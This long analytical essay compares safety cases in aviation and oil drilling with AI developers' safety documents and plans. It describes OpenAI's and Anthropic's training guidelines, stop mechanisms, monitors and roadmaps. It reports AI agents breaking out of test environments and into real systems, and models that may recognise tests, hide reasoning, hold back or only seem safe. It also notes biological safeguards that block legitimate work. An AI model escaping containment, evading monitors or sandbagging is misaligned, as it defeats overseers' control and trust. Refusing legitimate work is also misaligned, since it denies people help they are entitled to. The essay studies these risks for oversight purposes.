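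The illustrative safety case uses an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. The safety case defines unacceptable risk as an annual chance of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Its evidence includes capability evaluations, expert consultation and a report from an outside red team. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to show that level of safety from observation alone. Nearly all the support must therefore come from the argument about why the model cannot cause the harm.

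The illustrative safety case also allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for further training with up to 10% of the computing power originally used to train the model. Once either allowance is used up, the developer must prepare a new safety case. This links the assumption about the model's improvement to an indicator and an action, but a real case would also have to specify whether the model stays available while the developer writes the new one.

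According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not make companies think about safety as a whole. They acknowledge that although practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, there is little empirical evidence that they are, and that some engineers say they give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write or review.

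### What safety engineers think AI developers left out

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. The argument for borrowing, as they reconstruct it, is that safety-critical industries use safety cases and their techniques can transfer to AI, so AI developers should use safety cases too. If none of the techniques transfers, the success of those industries is not a reason to expect success in AI.

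Their main complaint is that AI safety cases often start too late. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until the system is retired. In much of the AI literature, the safety case starts with a finished model and relies on tests in which the model did nothing dangerous to show that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also run tests, such as simulated bird strikes, but their confidence comes mainly from design decisions made long before. The equivalent for AI would include changing the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons. Before building a new kind of model, managers might also consider whether its reasoning will be harder to read.

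Feakins and colleagues also found faults in particular arguments. One published template offers evidence that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Another paper suggests that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think they may matter more for more capable ones, because people who cannot see inside a powerful system depend more on the organisation around it.

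This criticism is strongest where AI developers control the design. They choose the training data, the tasks, the network connections and the staff who can stop a run, and they can record their reasons for each choice. The criticism is weaker for the model itself. An engineer chooses the thickness of a turbine blade and can calculate what it will withstand, but nobody chooses a model's individual weights, and careful training decisions do not reliably produce the intended behaviour. Developers will therefore have to rely on tests more than an aircraft maker would for this part of the argument. Buhl and colleagues also used release only as their main example and said that safety cases might inform decisions about training.

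Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what a company has already decided. They do not accuse AI researchers of aiming for this, but warn that researchers could produce such safety cases by accident, as Britain's Ministry of Defence did for an aircraft.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led an independent inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009.

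Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely escaped and touched a very hot air pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire extinguishers. The safety case listed a fire in that area as a hazard but treated fuel leaks as improbable, although maintenance crews dealt with them regularly across the fleet. Comparing the estimate with the maintenance records could have shown that it was wrong.

The Nimrod Review blamed the failure of the aircraft's safety case largely on a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. People who already believed this had little reason to look for flaws in the safety case. The record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because by the 3/n rule, thirty years without a catastrophic fire show only that the chance of one somewhere in the fleet was probably below about 10% a year. AI companies could make the same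 mistake if they treat several years without a catastrophe as proof that the next model is safe.

The review process failed as well. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, without making this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, signed off the work without checking it properly. In November 2004 a hot-air pipe had burst on another Nimrod, which in Haddon-Cave's view should have made those responsible look at the danger again, but they treated it largely as an isolated fault.

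The critical assumption in this safety case was therefore false. The leak reports and the burst pipe were indicators of this, but nobody had connected them to the assumption. Corrective action was also missing, because the aircraft could keep flying while a hazard remained open.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would start by looking for danger instead of trying to prove safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered and rejected risk cases. The new name alone would probably have achieved little, since people who already believed the Nimrod was safe could have written a risk case with the same assumption.

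### BP's spill response plan

BP's plan for an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico had much of the detail that an assessor would ask for, although it was not a safety case. It ran to nearly 600 pages and listed contractors, equipment, telephone numbers and recovery rates. The federal regulator had approved it. On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed eleven workers and started a leak that lasted 87 days.

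Much of the plan's detail was wrong. It named walruses and sea lions among the animals to protect, though neither lives in the Gulf. *Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the national commission that investigated the spill, found that BP had copied part of this material from government websites without checking whether it applied. The plan also listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. Members of Congress found that four other oil companies had almost identical plans, some of which also listed walruses.

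These mistakes did not make the spill worse, but they showed that hardly anyone had read the plan as something they might need to use. The serious error was in the corrective action. BP had told regulators that it could skim about 490,000 barrels of oil a day. In July 2010 the *Washington Post* reported that skimming had averaged fewer than 900. BP had counted what its equipment could collect in suitable conditions, but the oil had spread in thin patches over a huge area and bad weather often kept the boats in port.

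Engineers also had no tested way to stop the leak quickly. The only established method was to drill a second well into the first, which takes months. They had to invent other methods while the oil flowed, and several failed before a new cap held. Detection was also poor. For about a month the official estimate was 5,000 barrels a day, and government scientists later put the flow at more than ten times that figure.

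BP's plan shows why a plan should not be judged by its format. It listed people, quantities and procedures, so a reviewer with a checklist might have given it a high score. A telephone call would have revealed that one of the listed experts was dead, and a realistic exercise at sea would probably have shown that the oil recovery figure was too high. An AI company's plan could have the same weakness if it states that a named engineer can disconnect a cluster within 30 minutes but nobody has ever asked that engineer to do it.

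### Plans that serve as symbols

Lee Clarke, an American sociologist, had described plans like BP's a decade earlier in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He called them fantasy documents. They promise control over a disaster that nobody knows how to control, and they serve mainly to persuade the public, regulators and often the organisation itself that someone is in charge. Planners wrote them because society expected a plan, although they had little relevant experience to base it on, and Clarke did not think they were usually lying.

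Planners in that position tend to argue by analogy. American officials planned to evacuate cities before a nuclear war as they would before a hurricane. The owner of the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island needed an emergency plan, but the local government refused to take part, so the company planned to have its own employees direct traffic and drive buses. This assumed that they would report for duty in a radiation emergency instead of looking after their families. The station never opened commercially, so nobody found out whether the assumption was true.

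The plan in Clarke's third case did get a test. The oil companies that shipped crude from Alaska had promised to reach a spill in Prince William Sound within about five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the response barge was out of service for repairs, and the equipment took about 14 hours to arrive. The plan's claim about corrective action was false. The main fault in the evacuation plans was an assumption with almost no evidence behind it. All three plans lacked detection, because no one had arranged an exercise that could reveal the weakness before a disaster did.

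Clarke chose striking failures, so his book cannot show how often such plans work. A plan that starts as a fantasy can also become realistic. After 1989 the Alaskan operators bought more equipment, provided escort vessels for loaded tankers and began to hold regular exercises, which let them test the plan before the next accident.

His explanation also fits AI well. The dangers are uncertain, nobody has experience of the worst ones, and governments and the public want assurance. Borrowing the safety case from aviation could itself be an argument from resemblance, much like comparing nuclear war with a hurricane. Feakins and colleagues make nearly the same point, saying that the comparison with older industries is worthless unless some of those industries' methods are adopted too.

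### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI was under this kind of pressure in September 2026, after its agents had broken out of their test environments. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that new behaviour at each level of capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as those for aviation or nuclear power.

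The technical requirements cover three areas. To keep a model from learning bad behaviour, developers review the training tasks and repair any that reward cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they should set blocking thresholds for this. To contain the model, they use versions of it from the current run to attack their own systems, and store records of its actions where nobody can change them. To detect misbehaviour, they monitor the run live and give staff a deadline for acknowledging urgent alerts.

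The guidelines also let any one reviewer veto a run. The reviewers include the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Company auditors must have enough access to check the argument. Leaders answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that this should count in their performance reviews.

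Several of these requirements address weaknesses that the earlier disasters exposed.

| Earlier failure | What OpenAI's guidelines require | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| People believed that the Nimrod was safe anyway | Someone from another team writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must reply | The dissenter knows too little about the run, or the reply is weak and nobody objects |
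| A burst pipe on one Nimrod did not reopen the safety case | The company has a plan to pause all affected runs when a new problem may invalidate the case | Nobody connects the problem with the claim it contradicts |
| BP's recovery figure had never faced a realistic test | Teams repeatedly attack the containment and fix what they find | The attacking model is weaker than the next one, or holds back |
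| The Alaskan response depended on a barge that was out of service | A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time | Someone acknowledges the alert but does nothing about it |

An automatic pause is one of the strongest items because it does not rely on a tired or reluctant employee to make a decision. But it depends on acknowledgement, and an engineer can acknowledge an alert without understanding it. A better rule would let the run continue only after someone had recorded what caused the alert and why it was safe to go on.

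Unlike a faulty aircraft, a misaligned model may already have produced training data for other models or graded their work, so switching it off would not remove its influence. IT之家 reports that developers should also be able to trace all such uses and undo their effects. If a company finds the fault a month late, it might have to discard a month of work on several models.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but that they would not add up to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on a list of known risks. He also wanted an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. That would have helped with the Nimrod, where the earlier burst pipe killed nobody and so was easy to set aside. He would also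 like vetoes at more levels of the company, since the named reviewers are all senior managers who may share the same reasons to continue.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes. In November OpenAI published a broader account of how it manages risk.

### The staged reviews of November

The safety reviews that OpenAI announced on 18 November treat research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident that the model is aligned. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. When employees begin to use a model for practical work, it gains access to more systems, and the company has to rely more on the model's alignment and on controls over what it may do.

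This answers part of the criticism from Feakins and colleagues, because the reviews begin well before release and the argument changes as the model's circumstances change. The oversight is less definite, since a group of safety advisers "may" review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A reader would want to know which decisions must go to these bodies and whether either body can reject them.

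OpenAI also built a central system, the Control Room, for stopping research work. It takes effect within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains how it works. Each task has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model requests permission from the Control Room before returning an answer. If someone has stopped the task, the Control Room denies permission. Stopping a task can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If the Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, no requests go through until it is working again.

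That last feature is a proper fallback, which BP did not have for its well. Someone can also check the 35-second figure on any working day by ordering a stop and timing it. Most of the delay will usually come before the order, in detecting the problem and deciding what to do. A monitor can trigger the stop automatically, which removes the time needed to decide but not the time needed to detect the problem. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet.

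The Insider also reports that every task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had described safety cases as something to aim for. It seems unlikely that the company met the nuclear industry's standard for every research task in that time, so the approved documents are probably closer to the "structured safety documentation" of September. They may still be useful, but calling them safety cases could easily lead staff and regulators to believe that the company has proved more than it has.

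Outsiders can help prevent this by testing the claims separately. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's new outside assessors, will examine whether models could secretly work against the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim matters most, because finding no such behaviour during internal use is weak evidence if a model can hide its reasoning.

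### Poor understanding and rapid change

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, wants AI companies to learn from nuclear and aviation engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thinks AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than those engineers, although irreversibly losing control of AI would be worse than any single meltdown. But the nuclear and aviation industries learned much of what they know from hundreds of accidents. If the worst AI accident could leave no chance to apply its lessons, AI developers have to learn from staged failures and blocked attempts instead.

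Poor understanding of the system affects some lessons much more than others. People could have corrected the Nimrod safety case and BP's plan without new science, by comparing an estimate with maintenance records, ringing a telephone number and holding a realistic exercise. AI companies can do equivalent checks now, however little they understand their models. Claims about networks, stop commands and who is on duty are ordinary engineering claims, so the methods of other industries apply to them almost unchanged.

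Those methods help much less with a claim about what a model will try to do. An aircraft engineer can list the ways a pipe might fail, because physics limits them, and can estimate failure rates from thousands of similar pipes. Nobody can write a comparable list for a model's intentions, and each new model may differ from the last. A developer that gives the probability of misaligned behaviour to several decimal places is probably more like Clarke's planners than an aircraft engineer. It would do better to assume that the model may be hostile and argue that containment would hold anyway, for as long as that argument remains plausible.

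Speed creates a separate problem. The Nimrod safety case took about four years to write, for an aircraft that had been in service for more than thirty. OpenAI was deciding whether to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after Astra came out. Suppose a safety case takes r days to write and review, and the model changes beyond its scope every s days. If work continues during the review, the company operates without a current safety case for this share of the time:

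r / s

If each review takes 10 days and a new model arrives every 30 days, the company lacks a current safety case a third of the time. If the review takes 30 days or more, the company never has one. The alternative is to stop work during each review, which in the first example would take up a third of the working time.

A developer can shorten the review by reusing the parts that have not changed. The inspection of the network may stay valid for months, but the attempts to break out need repeating with every stronger model. Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting a safety case into separate documents, because the stages of development affect each other. The developer can instead keep one overall argument and record which change would make each piece of evidence out of date. It could also write the case for a somewhat more capable model than the one it has, as Buhl and colleagues suggested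 with their allowance for improvement. The case could then stay valid for longer, but its claim would be harder to support because nobody can test the more capable model yet.

If these measures are not enough, the developer has to slow down or proceed without a current argument. In its proposal of 30 November, OpenAI accepted that the argument should come first. The company cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Aircraft makers face less of this pressure, because their rivals must also show that an airliner is safe before a regulator will certify it.

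## How critics tell a plan from a statement of intentions

In December 2022, Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* called on Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans for making advanced AI safe. Bensinger was writing on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They disagreed with the approach OpenAI had recently published, which they summed up as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but they praised OpenAI for having a plan and saying what it was.

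Bensinger wanted plans, even though he did not expect events to follow them, because they "force the project to concretely state their crucial assumptions in one place", where people can notice that two of them conflict. Suppose a company's safety researchers assume they will have two years to study a new kind of model before it becomes dangerous, while its product team intends to release one within a year. The conflict is only apparent when someone compares the two assumptions. If new evidence overturns an assumption, a written plan also lets the company trace which decisions depended on it.

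Yudkowsky's impression was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, not even a secret one. Soares guessed that individual employees had plans, or parts of plans, that their organisations had not agreed on. Bensinger had not shown either company a draft, and wrote that he hoped all this was completely wrong.

Some readers thought Bensinger should have asked the companies first. One argued that a paid and influential critic ought to meet a higher standard than an ordinary forum user. Bensinger replied that a norm of checking with companies would stop many people from criticising them, and offered to correct the post if company staff responded. Another reader would have been very surprised if the companies had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if they had no agreed view or clear document. This reader defended the companies' competence but conceded most of Bensinger's point,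 since nobody can check unwritten ideas against each other.

### Five tests

Critics have since suggested several ways to tell whether a document is a plan. BlueDot Impact asks whether anyone would know if an AI safety plan was working. Applied strictly, this test requires the author to name an observation that would count as failure. BlueDot also asks what happens if a key assumption proves wrong or a major component fails. A company that relies on one line of research should be able to say what it will do if that research produces nothing.

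Another test, from the researcher Andy Matuschak, is whether following the plan could ever require its author to do something unwelcome. If every possible finding leads to training the next model, the plan has no influence on whether to train it. In a piece titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak criticised Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) for not discussing incentives. Founders, investors and employees all gain if the company moves faster, so he wanted an extended justification for any claim that they would hold back.

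This is in some tension with another of BlueDot's criteria, that a feasible plan should not generally need anyone to act strongly against their own interests. A plan can satisfy both if someone else can enforce the step that goes against the company's interests, or if the company has made skipping that step worse for itself than taking it.

Yudkowsky judges a plan by its chance of success. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept any method that made a powerful AI less than roughly certain to kill everyone, but he wants "justifiable cause to believe" that it would work. An author who is only "optimistic" might mean a 60% chance or a 95% chance, and those figures call for very different decisions when human survival is at stake.

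The remaining test is whether the plan binds anyone. thezvi applied it to version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the accompanying roadmap, and found nothing that seemed likely to constrain the company in an important way. Anthropic can change either document at any time, so he concluded that both rest on trust.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, looked much more like a plan than most documents of its time. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead a new team, and OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem.

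OpenAI wanted to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it at vast scale. Other AI systems would help to judge work that people find hard to evaluate. OpenAI would automate the search for problems in the new system's behaviour and internal workings. Researchers would also deliberately train some misaligned models to confirm that their methods caught the worst cases.

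OpenAI's announcement was fairly clear about what would count as failure. The deadline is July 2027, and a solution must include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. The announcement also named two assumptions that might fail: that models will generalise well once in use, and that they cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. It gave no indicator that would show whether either assumption had failed.

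OpenAI said much less about what would follow a failure. If it did not reach very high confidence in its solutions, it hoped its findings would let itself and others "plan appropriately". It did not say that it would then slow down, and it gave no probability of success. South China Morning Post reported that Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate, objected that the human-level system could run amok before anyone got it to work on safety.

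The promise of computing power was the part that most clearly bound the company, but its wording was ambiguous. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The table applies three readings the source mentioned to an invented company with 100,000 chips. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading | Due after ten months | Due after four years |
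|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 16,700 chip-years | 80,000 chip-years |
| 5% in every year | 4,200 chip-years | 20,000 chip-years |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 830 chip-years | 20,000 chip-years |

A team that had received 830 chip-years after ten months would be exactly on schedule under one reading of the promise, but under another it would have a twentieth of what it was due by then. The percentage also referred to computing power secured by July 2023, so if OpenAI's total doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 1.25% of that total four years later.

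According to Kahn, half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to 20%, however that figure was interpreted. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people, ten months after announcing it.

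All these sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the trouble began. Most said it got worse after the board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. Leike supported the general account under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and described an approach centred on testing the models OpenAI was developing. They may have had good reasons for the change, but the original announcement had not said what finding would justify it.

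OpenAI could also have argued that it had broken no promise, because it had dedicated the computing power to the problem, not exclusively to the team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute. A usable pledge would have read something like "this team will have at least 5,000 chips every quarter from October 2023, and we will publish the number within 30 days of each quarter's end". Anyone could then have spotted a shortfall by the end of January 2024, almost four months before Kahn's article.

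### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic published "Core Views" in March 2023, three months after Bensinger's challenge. "Core Views" says it is too early to predict how hard AI safety will be, so it describes what the company would do in each of three scenarios.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are already largely sufficient to align advanced AI | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with wider social risks |
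| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough research can prevent it | Identify the dangers, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control systems much more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and sound the alarm, so that institutions can prevent such systems |

If the pessimistic scenario were close to the truth, Anthropic might instead put its effort into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime. The document therefore does better than OpenAI's announcement on two tests. It says what the company would do if its safety methods failed, and some of those actions would be very unwelcome to a company that sells AI.

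The difficulty is knowing which scenario is real. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, since a model could pass hard tests either because it was safe or because it was good at seeming safe. Some invented figures show how misleading this could be. Suppose the chances of the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios are 30%, 50% and 20%. Suppose also that a model would pass a certain test 90% of the time in either extreme scenario and 50% of the time in the intermediate one. The overall chance of a pass is:

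0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.70

After a pass, the chance of the pessimistic scenario rises to 0.18 / 0.70, or about 26%.

Anthropic hoped to solve this problem with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It thought telling the two extremes apart would be "merely very difficult" with interpretability and nearly impossible without it. Until it had sufficient evidence, it would act as if the pessimistic scenario might be true. But it did not say what evidence would be sufficient or who would judge it, so an outsider could not tell when the company should change course. It also did not estimate the chance of each scenario, although it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%.

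Matuschak also asked how Anthropic's actions would affect other developers. This matters most in the pessimistic scenario, where the company's main task is to persuade others to stop. Anthropic's influence over them is then a critical assumption, but he found no discussion of it.

"Core Views" was openly non-binding. It said that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless" and described Anthropic's research plans as short-term bets. It also announced that Anthropic would soon make commitments that outsiders could check. Anthropic did so that September, in a policy that included a pledge to pause. It withdrew that pledge in 2026.

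### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, covered in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is more concrete. Anthropic (2026) publishes dated goals, partly because a public deadline helps it coordinate many departments, and logs each change. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) keeps the original wording, so outsiders can compare what the company first said with what it did. The table covers goals from February 2026 that Anthropic has since completed or retired.

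| Goal | Due | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two under way by 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | None stated | Marked as fulfilled on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to act | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
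| Find jailbreaks better than the outsiders whom Anthropic pays to look for them | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal shows how useful a stated measure of success can be. Anthropic had said it would compare its own findings with those of the outsiders. It then built an automated system and tried it on eight questions against three generations of its biological weapons safeguards. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other, taking a day or two where people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the 24 comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same eight questions. Still, a critic knows exactly what the company claims and, with access to the system, could try to repeat the comparison.

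Results for the constitution goal were mixed. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in interpretability, but reported that it had become an important part of its checks. It had also promised to challenge its own arguments for alignment thoroughly, and admitted doing so less extensively than it had intended. Finally, it reviewed a representative sample of training data, but stopped doing this routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed.

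Dropping a check that finds nothing can be sensible only if the check would have caught a real fault. Anthropic designed this check to catch serious conflicts with the constitution that Claude itself could detect, so a flaw in Claude's judgement might have hidden the problem from the reviewer too. The update does not give the sample size or state whether anyone had planted faults in the sample.

Anthropic's roadmap has had no dated goal for alignment since October. Anthropic says it is considering which goals would be most effective and will keep the public constitution up to date. It thinks AI might automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, and still counts systematic alignment audits among them. The main security goal, to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, is not due until July 2027.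 Because Anthropic published both dates, outsiders can point out that, by its own estimate, such AI could arrive months before the security work is finished.

The roadmap does not tie any of this to a decision about training or release, so it would not require Anthropic to delay a model if security work were late.

| Test | Superalignment (2023) | "Core Views" (2023) | Roadmap (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
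| Names an observation that would count as failure | Yes, but only at the end of four years | In general terms, with no measure | Yes for most single goals, no for safety as a whole |
| Says what happens if a main part fails | Hardly at all | Yes | Only that Anthropic will report or revise the goal |
| Could require something unwelcome | Giving up computing power | Helping to halt AI development | Spending money and staff time |
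| Gives a chance of success | No | No | In words, for several goals |
| Binds anyone | In principle, but too vaguely to enforce | No | No, though it leaves a public record |

The texts compensate for one another's weaknesses. A company could combine them by attaching dated measurements to the branches of "Core Views", so that it would switch branches if it saw a particular result by a particular month.

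### What developers say in reply

Their main defence is that nobody can schedule research into an unsolved problem. For example, the roadmap records that in May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of a project on isolated computer networks by four and a half months, because it thought broader security work would bring greater benefits sooner. After early discussions, it also doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. If Anthropic judged correctly, holding it to the original date would have made its models less secure.

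Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, rejects the idea that a developer must either know how to align superintelligence or do nothing. He says in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* that his team usually plans three months to five years ahead. Wiblin, who interviewed him in December 2025, reports that Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely and expects to see problems coming. Shah's approach depends on approximate continuity, one of DeepMind's stated assumptions. He also acknowledges some risk when AI first becomes powerful enough to take over, because methods that worked on weaker systems may then fail.

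Developers add that a threshold fixed too early may measure the wrong thing, and that publishing some details would help attackers. Bensinger allowed for secrecy from the start, as long as a plan was still much more concrete than a promise to be conscientious. Anthropic removes sensitive passages from the public roadmap but gives the full version to all full-time employees, its board and the trust that oversees the company's mission. This gives many people a chance to notice a discrepancy, though all of them have ties to the company.

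Dario Amodei also wants critics to consider what Anthropic has done. In October 2026 he replied to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies and had complained about the withdrawn pause pledge, among other things. In the reply, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei defends the changes to the policy as necessary flexibility and lists safety measures that cost the company business. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but delayed their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Its biological safeguards also block so much legitimate work that competitors advertise their own as less restrictive.

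These measures are better evidence of sincerity than any document. thezvi agrees that they involved sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. The measures show that Anthropic was willing to lose months or customers, but a long halt would mean a much larger loss. An outsider also cannot infer from past conduct which future observation would lead the company to stop.

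None of these replies removes the need for a developer to state what observation would count as failure. The developer can revise its answer every month, as long as it always has a current one and keeps the old versions. If the details are dangerous to publish, it can give them to an outside reviewer. The less a developer can predict, the more reason it has to prepare a fallback. Flexibility also makes the test of unwelcome actions more important, because a company that can reinterpret its plan at any time will be tempted to choose the interpretation it prefers.

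Critics can still reasonably expect a plan to give a rough range for its chance of success, although nobody can justify a figure as precise as 83% for solving alignment. A range lets outsiders check the forecaster against results, which a phrase such as "moderate confidence" does not. For example, if a company gave ten independent goals an 80% chance each, it should meet about eight. If its forecasts were accurate, it would meet four or fewer less than 1% of the time, so such a result would show that they were too confident.

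Whether a plan should bind its author depends on who relies on it. OpenAI needed freedom to change its research methods, and dropping one that did not work would have wronged nobody. The computing pledge was different because OpenAI had published it in an announcement that invited researchers to join the team. A promise that persuades people to change jobs or a government to hold back should be much harder to withdraw than a research goal.

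### Objections from both extremes

Some critics think all of these documents address the wrong problem. In *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, Shapira argues that AI companies study the quirks of current models and assume the results will help them predict much more powerful ones. He compares current models to early computers, whose behaviour depended on the peculiarities of vacuum tubes. Nobody needs to study the transistors in a modern computer to predict what a program will do. Shapira expects that a mature AI will likewise be very good at bringing about whatever outcomes it aims for, and that researchers will learn nothing useful from its "personality". He believes no one is working on how to control such a system and that "there is no Plan B".

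If Shapira is right, a company could meet every goal on Anthropic's roadmap and still be unprepared. But his argument relies heavily on the analogy, and a well-built computer still runs whatever program someone gives it. A powerful AI's aims would still matter, and they might depend on how people trained it. Researchers could test part of his claim by recording how well their findings about one model predict the behaviour of the next. If those predictions became steadily worse as models improved, his view would gain support. If they stayed accurate, he could still say that the break will come later, but he should then say at what level of capability he expects it.

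Critics at the other extreme doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. Two long-standing supporters of technological progress, writing in Breakthrough Journal, ask for the same scrutiny of the assumptions and mathematics behind claims of catastrophic risk. They say they have no special expertise in AI but have spent years examining predictions of environmental collapse. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and the plausible remedies are less sweeping.

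Their best example is a 2025 RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction. They report that the study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but considered it plausible that an AI could secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gas to cause extinction. They ask why an AI able to take over industry to make the gas could not also build more warheads. Bensinger hoped written plans would expose this kind of inconsistency, and written predictions of disaster can expose it too.

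Other parts of their case are weaker. They call misalignment incoherent because people apply the word both to a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys by hacking a website. The problem disappears if obeying the order counts as misuse. They also say there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and that every prominent incident happened in testing or training. Readers can at least tell what observation would count against this claim. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face's real systems in July 2026 were taking part in a test.

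## What the law asks of published plans and how they score

Four legal texts now set out what developers of frontier models must write down: the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. All four cover thresholds and safeguards, but only the European Code requires a company to state what would undermine its case for safety.

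### Four legal texts compared

The July 2025 Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they meet the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

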